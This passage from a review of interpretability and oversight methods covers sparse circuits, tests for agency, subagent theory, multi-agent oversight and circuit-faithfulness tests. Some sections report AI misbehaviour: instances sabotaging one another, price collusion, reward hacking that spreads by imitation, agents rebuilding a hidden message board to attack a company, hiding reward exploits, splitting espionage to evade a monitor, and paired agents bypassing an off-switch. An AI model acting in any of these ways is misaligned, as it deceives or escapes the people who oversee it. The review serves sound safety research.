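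The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small cannot do the tasks in tests of dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues did not try mixture-of-experts models. They expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. The overseer also has to name the subject before training begins, so the method can't help an auditor looking for an ability nobody anticipated.

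### Weight-sparse transformers

A developer can also make every function easier to find without deciding in advance where each should go. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

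Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

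Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Such successful predictions are better evidence than a small circuit, because they concern the whole model's behaviour on inputs that the analysts had not used to find the circuit.

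A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The small circuits may also not be the ones the models use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in size but found that the search could produce circuits for tasks the model does not do. In one test, the correct answer was defined as "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this meaningless task correctly more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

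Drori also used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people are always opposite sexes, a circuit can succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's. The full model had to be matching the first name, because it also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people were the same sex. Many of the extracted circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on those prompts.

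These results count against the search procedure, not against sparse training. Drori also mostly set unused nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The figure of one-sixteenth therefore needs checking with a better search. The prediction about long lists still stands because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds evidence at a smaller scale, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

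Most overseers will have to work with ordinary models that already exist. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes its circuit units from such models without training a sparse one. Gao and colleagues instead train a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and carried the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

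They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to save computation. So far, each of their demonstrations has changed one choice of token in a four-layer model.

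## Deciding when to treat a system or part of it as an agent

In Cloud and colleagues' grid game, one expert is easiest to describe by its goal, which is to reach diamonds. Describing it this way helps an overseer predict what will happen when something gets in the way. If an overseer blocks a component that only raises the score of one word, the behaviour ends, but a system that pursues a goal may find another route. Researchers have proposed several tests for what counts as an agent, and they give different results for a thermostat, a chess program and a language model playing a bank robber in a story.

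### Usefulness and adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as the view that an agent is something whose behaviour people can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective. A chess program such as AlphaZero fits this description well, because assuming that it plays to win lets us predict many of its moves. A thermostat barely fits, because assuming that it "wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts nothing we couldn't predict from a quick look at its wiring. When a language model writes a story about a robber, the robber's wish to reach the vault helps us predict what the model will write next, but only until the story ends, so the stance fits the character better than it fits the model.

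A system can also look purposeful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate this with a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will choose left. Further experiments can separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting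 its choice to the ice, which would show that position was only a means to getting the cheese.

The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat passes if the experimenter counts the design process as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The finished program usually fails because its weights no longer change, but the training process passes.

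Whether the chess program would adapt to a rule change depends on how it picks its moves. If someone changed how knights move, a frozen network that goes straight from position to move would keep playing by the old rules. A program that searches ahead using a rulebook would adapt once someone edited the rulebook. The language model's weights are frozen too, but a prompt can describe new consequences. If the user adds that the vault's alarm now unlocks the door, the robber will probably set it off. The model together with its prompt can therefore adapt without retraining, at least to consequences the text mentions.

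A diagram that includes the process that created a system can reveal a goal that a diagram of the finished system leaves out. To stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme opinions, some researchers had proposed rewarding the systems for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past users' behaviour. If recommendations began to change people's opinions in a different way, the predicted clicks would change and the recommendations would change with them, so the system would still be adapting to its influence on people.

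### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of four choices. The observer chooses a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions, a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. For example, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the boundary includes its designers.

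Each choice can change whether a system counts as an agent. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless the observer has a reason to exclude such goals. A program with a fixed rule adapts if adapting means changing its output in response to its input, but not if it means changing the rule. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers could choose between frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour, but leave open which principle is right.

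Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they look instead for a condition inside the system. A Class I system turns input into output without memory. A Class II system has internal states but handles them by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, past activity changes the rule itself. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

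Their own examples suggest that the classes also depend on a frame. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use both names for a control that is either fully on or fully off. Many such thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, and between the two they stay in their previous state. This is a small memory, and the thermostat's class depends on whether the observer counts it. The language model is even harder to place, because its rule stays the same throughout a conversation if the rule is its weights, but changes with every message if the rule is how it answers the next one. A chess network has a fixed rule during a game but is part of a Class III system during training.

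Abel and colleagues have the stronger argument, but a judgement that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong. A train passenger's speed depends on whether observers measure it against the train or the ground, but observers who use the same reference get the same number. An overseer can choose the frame based on what they need to know. Someone who wants to know what a model might do tonight should leave out its training process, while someone worried about the next version should include it.

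A stricter standard comes from biology. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, contrast a thermostat, whose purpose comes from its user or designer, with an organism, whose parts serve to keep it going. This standard may help explain life, but it is less useful for oversight because a chess program plays just as well with a goal its engineers gave it.

### Planners and personas inside one network

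An analyst who can see inside a network can check whether it represents an outcome in advance and whether that representation controls the steps that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found features for "rabbit" active before the model began the second line. The model ended the line with "habit" when they suppressed these features, and with "green" when they added the concept "green".

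The model had apparently chosen the last word first and then written the line to end on it. Changing that choice changed the words leading up to it, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues' test requires. However, the evidence concerns only one line of verse, so it does not show that the model has a general planner, a set of components that works out how to reach many different goals. Researchers could look for one by giving a model unrelated goals and checking whether the same components choose the steps each time.

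A persona is a character expressed in a model's text, such as a bank robber or a helpful assistant. Researchers can measure and steer some individual traits, such as refusal, through a single direction in the activations. A persona would count as a separate component only if its traits changed together. For example, an intervention that made the robber honest should also change how the robber treats hostages, and the same internal state should predict both traits on new prompts.

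Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that a model can tie a goal to a character. They studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this when asked. The mechanisms behind this goal were embedded in the model's representation of the Assistant, the character it plays in conversation. An overseer who tested the model only while it was playing other characters might have missed them.

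### Subagents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes mathematically how several agents could make up one model. It defines an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which an organism acts to bring about what it predicts, so the outcomes it makes likely are the ones it prefers. If agent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o), its welfare when o happens is log Pᵢ(o). Lee and colleagues chose this measure because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

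The agents combine by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. The formula suits neural networks because most language models add up contributions to each token's score before turning the scores into probabilities, and adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them. An agent benefits from joining the pool if its average welfare is at least as high when outcomes follow P as when they follow its own distribution.

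Suppose there are two outcomes, A and B, and two agents with equal weights. Agent 1 gives A a probability of 0.9, and agent 2 gives it 0.4. The pool's unscaled value for A is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and for B it is √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.245. These sum to 0.845, so the pool gives A a probability of 0.6 ÷ 0.845 = 0.71.

| Agent | Probability of A | Average welfare alone | Average welfare in the pool | Change |
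|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.742 | −0.417 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.673 | −0.799 | −0.126 |

Both agents lose because the pooled probability of A always lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Agent 1 would gain only if it were above 0.9, and agent 2, which favours B, would gain only if it were below 0.4. If both had favoured A, the less confident agent would have gained and the more confident one would have lost. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes and two agents have different beliefs, any pool that helps one agent hurts the other.

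With three or more outcomes, every member can gain from pooling. Suppose agent 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.699, 0.3 and 0.001, and agent 2 has the same distribution with B and C swapped. The pool gives A about 0.953 and the others about 0.024 each. Each agent's second choice becomes much less likely because the other agent gives it almost no probability, but A, the first choice of both, becomes much more likely. Each agent's average welfare rises from −0.618 to −0.533.

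Other theorems limit when every agent in a group can benefit from pooling their distributions. They never all benefit if the pool is a plain weighted average, which amounts to picking one agent at random to decide. For some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. When every member does benefit, a slightly different pooled distribution will also split into members that all gain. But an agent may gain while one of the subagents inside it loses.

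Lee and colleagues use the theory to explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be friendly sometimes makes it easier to bring out a hostile character. In the theory, if a friendly persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays almost constant, an opposed persona must gain weight or other friendly personas must lose it. This follows almost directly from the assumption that overall behaviour barely changes. Fine-tuning often penalises large changes, but its purpose is to change behaviour, so it is an open question how often the assumption holds.

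They also prove that, for the same small overall change, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than reinforcing the friendly one alone. Both theorems are about the probability model, so a developer would need experiments on trained networks before relying on either.

### Whether the theory can identify subagents

The theory cannot find subagents by itself because, by another of its theorems, any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of distinct subagents. A pool of 0.71 could come from agents with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, or equally from 0.75 and 0.67. Only the first pair includes a subagent that opposes the model's favoured outcome, and an overseer who saw only the model's output could not tell the two cases apart. The theory therefore takes the subagents as given and describes how they would combine.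 Lee and colleagues accept that their components need not be interpretable or match any circuit or persona in a trained model.

The definition is also very permissive. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time defines a probability distribution, so it has preferences and welfare by this definition, but its odds stay the same whatever heads would lead to. In a transformer, with the final rescaling held fixed, each attention head adds its own contribution to the token scores, so each head would count as an agent too. To justify calling a component an agent, a researcher would need evidence that it changes its contribution when the consequences change. The mathematics could then describe how these components bargain or conflict.

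### Groups that act as one agent

The same problem arises when several agents seem to form a larger one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a single agent if a simpler causal model with one decision-maker correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. They note that anything counts as an agent if it is treated as indifferent to every outcome, so they also require an agent's behaviour to change with circumstances.

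Their main example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train programs by reward. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic aims to predict the reward accurately. Neither part alone aims to maximize reward, but the pair does. If an experimenter changes which actions earn a reward but holds the critic fixed, the actor's behavior stays the same, so it does not appear to pursue reward. If the critic can adjust, its ratings change and so do the actor's choices. An overseer who tested each part separately would miss the pair's goal.

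### The model, the instance or the team

For language models, the unit of oversight could be the model (the weights that every copy shares), a running instance (one copy together with its instructions and everything it has read so far), or a team of instances with their shared files and messages. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability has to extend to such teams, because current methods mostly suit single models.

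Copies of one model often make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents across a company could likewise all make the same bad decision, and the overseer would have to look for its cause in the model or in what the agents had all been told.

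But identical weights do not guarantee shared goals. Anthropic gave three instances of one model the job of translating the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. The instances assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged them, for example by locking their accounts. An audit of the weights alone would not have shown which instances would come into conflict, because that depended on their instructions. (With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.)

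A team of agents can also have a problem that no member's instructions mention. Agents in a simulated market were each told to maximise their own profit, and together they kept prices up. They did this even when they had no private channel to communicate through, by matching one another's public prices to the penny.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating spreads among agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the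 agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end.

Agents with a cheating neighbour might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the experiments in which Vaid changed only the record of teammates' work are stronger evidence of influence. Adding one accepted cheat to this record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

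After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. The weights never changed, so most of the habit was in the conversation, and restarting the instance removed most of it. Adding one line to the shared record, stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, cut copying from 96% to 68%, so a team's record is also one of its components.

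The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

A real incident suggests that the social effect also occurs outside experiments. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, coordinating through a hidden message board. In its written reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents set it up again.

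Anderson considers two explanations. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Rebuilding the board fits the second explanation, but agents that each wanted the answers for themselves would have done the same. A better test would use an action that helps the swarm but leaves the agent taking it somewhat worse off, and check whether agents take it more often as its value to the swarm rises. The incident is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. Agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

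### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the work on natural latents, argues that good properties of the parts do not automatically carry over to the whole. An engineer can understand transistors, processors, programming languages and the code that trains a neural network, and still not understand the trained network. Many simple tools could be assembled into something that pursues goals, and many well-meaning agents into an organisation that does harm. Checking that every logic gate in a computer does nothing suspicious would not prevent a malicious program from running. Splitting a system into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to check, but leaves more connections between them to explain.

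The example of the engineer is weaker than it seems because it assumes that the engineer knows how the parts fit together. Engineers routinely build large systems from parts they understand, but they can do this because they design the connections between the parts. In a trained network, the weights determine those connections, and the engineer does not understand the weights. The argument therefore shows that an account of the parts is incomplete without an account of their interactions, but it does not show that such an account is impossible. This supports Bushnaq and colleagues' decision to test components in combination.

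Wentworth allows an exception for alignment, because agents that can foresee what the whole organisation will do, and that want it to behave well, could each act accordingly. Experiments partly support both the argument and the exception. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of the same model on 12 business tasks. One task was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than single models did, but followed Anthropic's published principles less well. On the consulting tasks, the teams scored 0.48 lower for following the principles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

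The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, and agents that raised concerns were ignored by their colleagues, who stopped emailing them. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost vanished on a task about treating sepsis, but it persisted on one about recommending news. Better models can therefore close the gap, but not reliably. The comparison does not show whether greater capability or better alignment training was responsible. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in most scenarios for the GPT models they tested.

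Monitoring one instance at a time can also miss deliberate misuse. Anderson describes how hackers had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for other instances to carry out, which left such a monitor little chance of recognising the attack.

The last premise concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people stop or correct it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study agents that can act at once, switch themselves off, or wait for a person who may stop them. The person sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough in its action prefers not to ask. If the agent believes that the action is worth μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, it is willing to wait when

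|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values of two agents' actions simply add up, the pair is corrigible exactly when each agent is corrigible alone. They also show that this can fail when the values combine in other ways.

Suppose μ is 1, σ is 2 and β is 1 for each of two agents. The limit is then 2, so either agent would wait if it were alone. But suppose the two actions together bring an extra benefit of 3. If one agent expects the other to act, its own action adds 4 on average, which is above the limit, so it acts without asking. The other agent reasons in the same way, and neither would do better by waiting while the other acts. An overseer who had tested each agent separately would have seen it wait, and so would have approved both.

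## Testing a decomposition by intervention

Testing parts one at a time can be misleading, whether they are components of a circuit or agents in a pair. Even when disabling an attention head changes the answer, the head could be performing any of several operations. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs).

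The table lists the main tests in rough order of strength.

| Test | What a pass shows, for the inputs tested |
|---|---|
| Removing a component changes the output | The component matters |
| Faithfulness: the circuit works without the rest of the network | The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour |
| Completeness: the circuit and the full network still match after losing the same parts | The circuit includes the backups as well as the main parts |
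| Minimality: every part of the circuit makes a difference | The circuit contains nothing superfluous |
| Interchange intervention: swapping a state between runs has the effect that an algorithm predicts | The state plays the role that the algorithm assigns to it |
| Causal scrubbing: swapping everything that the explanation treats as interchangeable makes no difference | The explanation leaves out nothing that the network relies on |
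| Prediction: the explanation also works on new kinds of input | The explanation covers more than the cases used to find it |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined these three criteria to test the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Let F(C) be the average task score when the analyst disables everything outside circuit C, and let F(M) be the full model's score. C \ K means the circuit with a further set of parts, K, disabled.

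Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.

C is minimal if, for every part v of C, there is at least one subset K of the other parts such that removing v after removing K changes F by a large amount, i.e. |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The earlier network outputs the larger of A and B. Suppose both equal 1 and disabling a part sets it to 0. The network also contains a part D that has no effect.

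| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, the output is 1 | No: without A, the circuit gives 0 and the network gives 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once B is gone, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0 |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never changes anything |

An analyst who checked only faithfulness would accept all three circuits.

The name circuit has 26 heads, which give about 67 million subsets K, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit stayed close to the full model. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between the circuit and the full model, and found gaps of up to 3.09. This is large compared with the full model's score of 3.56, so the circuit probably leaves out something important.

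*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) checks completeness more quickly by removing the circuit and testing whether the rest of the network can still do the task. In the example, B still gives 1 after the analyst removes A, so A alone is incomplete. This takes one comparison instead of millions. But it would miss a backup that relies on another part of the circuit, because removing the circuit disables that backup too.

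Many papers report faithfulness as the circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's, 100 × F(C)/F(M), which can exceed 100. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 189 heads that outperformed the full model on its task. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a circuit that scores above the model is as unfaithful as one that scores below it by the same amount. The removed heads may have been making the right answer less likely, and an overseer who wants to predict when the model will fail needs to know about them.

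### What takes the place of a disabled part

An analyst who disables a component has to replace its output with some value, and the choice of value can change the score. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average over a set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation, or patching from an altered prompt, replaces the current prompt's deviation with the altered prompt's.

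Suppose a circuit adds 5 to the score of the right answer on this prompt and one component outside the circuit adds another 5, so the full score is 10. The outside component adds 4 on average and 2 on the altered prompt.

| Value given to the outside component | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 50% |
| Its average | 9 | 90% |
| Its value on the altered prompt | 7 | 70% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider the mean and resample methods more principled, partly because they preserve information that every prompt shares, such as general grammar. This suits an analyst who wants to isolate one task. But someone who plans to delete the component permanently needs the zero-ablation result, because deletion removes the average too.

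Zero and mean ablation give similar results in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how closely the damage from the two methods correlated across many grammatical tasks. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling five heads important for school mathematics problems cut performance by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. An analyst can therefore check a model's average activations first to see whether the choice of method is likely to matter.

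The score also depends on whether the test removes whole components or single connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy under zero ablation if every selected component retained all its outgoing connections. When the test also removed the connections outside the circuit, accuracy fell to 0.5% or less. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, so the studies' faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

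Some methods search for the replacement value instead of fixing it in advance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant damages the model least. The adversarial masks used in parameter decomposition are instead chosen by searching for the most damaging values.

### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later layers compensate for a disabled component, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main name-copying heads at once, the circuit's logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified eight backup heads. Four closely resembled the main heads before the main heads were disabled, but the others did not, and one of those seemed to copy the subject of a clause. An analyst who looked only at normal behaviour could easily have overlooked that one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the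 model learned to tolerate such failures because it was trained with dropout.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer's score, and later heads add 2.8 more than usual when it is disabled. Disabling the head then lowers the score by only 0.2. If the analyst also holds the later heads at their original activations, the score falls by the full 3. An editor can use the first figure to predict the effect of deleting the head, and an investigator can use the second to measure what the head contributed to the original answer.

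Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so a correction estimated on one set of prompts may be wrong for another. Interventions can also exaggerate a component's role. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden change apparently disturbs other regions that can function without the silenced one.

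### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A faithful circuit is only a list of parts and connections. To claim that the parts carry out a particular algorithm, an analyst needs a stricter standard, called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables matches a set of the network's internal states, and setting the variable changes the algorithm's output in the same way as setting those states changes the network's output.

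*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests this with interchange interventions. As in activation patching, the analyst copies one internal state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Before doing so, however, the analyst uses the algorithm to predict the exact result.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, holds the sum in a particular state, and then adds z. With base input (1, 2, 3) the network gives 6, and with source input (4, 5, 6) it gives 15. If the state holds the first sum, copying it from the source run into the base run replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

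An output of 12 is encouraging, but the model could still be starting with a different pair of numbers. Running the test with a different source input distinguishes between these possibilities.

| What the state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
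| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

These competing hypotheses are realistic, since *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests all three partial sums as possible intermediate steps when GPT-2 small adds three numbers.

Analysts summarise many such tests by the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

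IIA = interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all interventions tested

If x, y and z can each be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. A network that added correctly and held x + y in the chosen state would score 100%. One that held y + z there would match the x + y algorithm in only 6.7% of pairs, so testing many pairs resolves the ambiguity left by the first pair. But the choice of pairs matters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

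Geiger and Lu's team applied the method to two networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences, using sentences with words such as "every" and "not every". A network based on BERT was right 88% of the time, and interventions showed that its internal states partly matched the steps of a logical procedure for the task. A simpler network was right 46% of the time, and interventions found no such match. This difference in internal structure is a plausible reason for the difference in accuracy.

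A variable often has no neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates a layer's activations before looking for the variable, so that the variable can lie along any set of directions. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers could not assign the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but they could find the variables after a rotation.

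The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) warns that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. A monitor needs that location, so its designer has to require that the map assign each variable to its own part of the network.

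### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a state carries the information that an explanation attributes to it. Causal scrubbing also tests whether anything the explanation leaves out affects the output. If a state in the adding network holds only x + y, replacing it with the state from any input with the same x + y should leave the output unchanged. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the replacement could come from (0, 3, 8), and the output should stay at 6. If the output changes, the state must also hold something else that the network uses.

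The full method makes random swaps of this kind wherever the explanation permits them and measures how much of the network's performance remains. It treats each path from input to output separately, so one activation can take different values on different paths. Miller and colleagues call the approach rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

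### When the alignment map does the work

Rotations are linear, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when analysts allow any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
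- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

The first four conditions are mild for most language models. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and produce new activations that make the network give that output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to supply the information and carry out the last step.

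The proof guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. On a small network for the yes-or-no task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps gave an IIA above 80% even when the network's weights were random. On the name task, they reached nearly 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these cases, since an untrained network cannot do the task, so the problem in practice extends beyond the theorem. However, IIA stayed at about 50% on the small network for an algorithm that copied the first object, apparently because the learned maps were not powerful enough.

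Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they allow every map, they can get a high score for an algorithm that the network does not use. There is no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although researchers have found such a variable in small recurrent networks. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default, but not a complete safeguard. They sometimes scored higher than the network's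 own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

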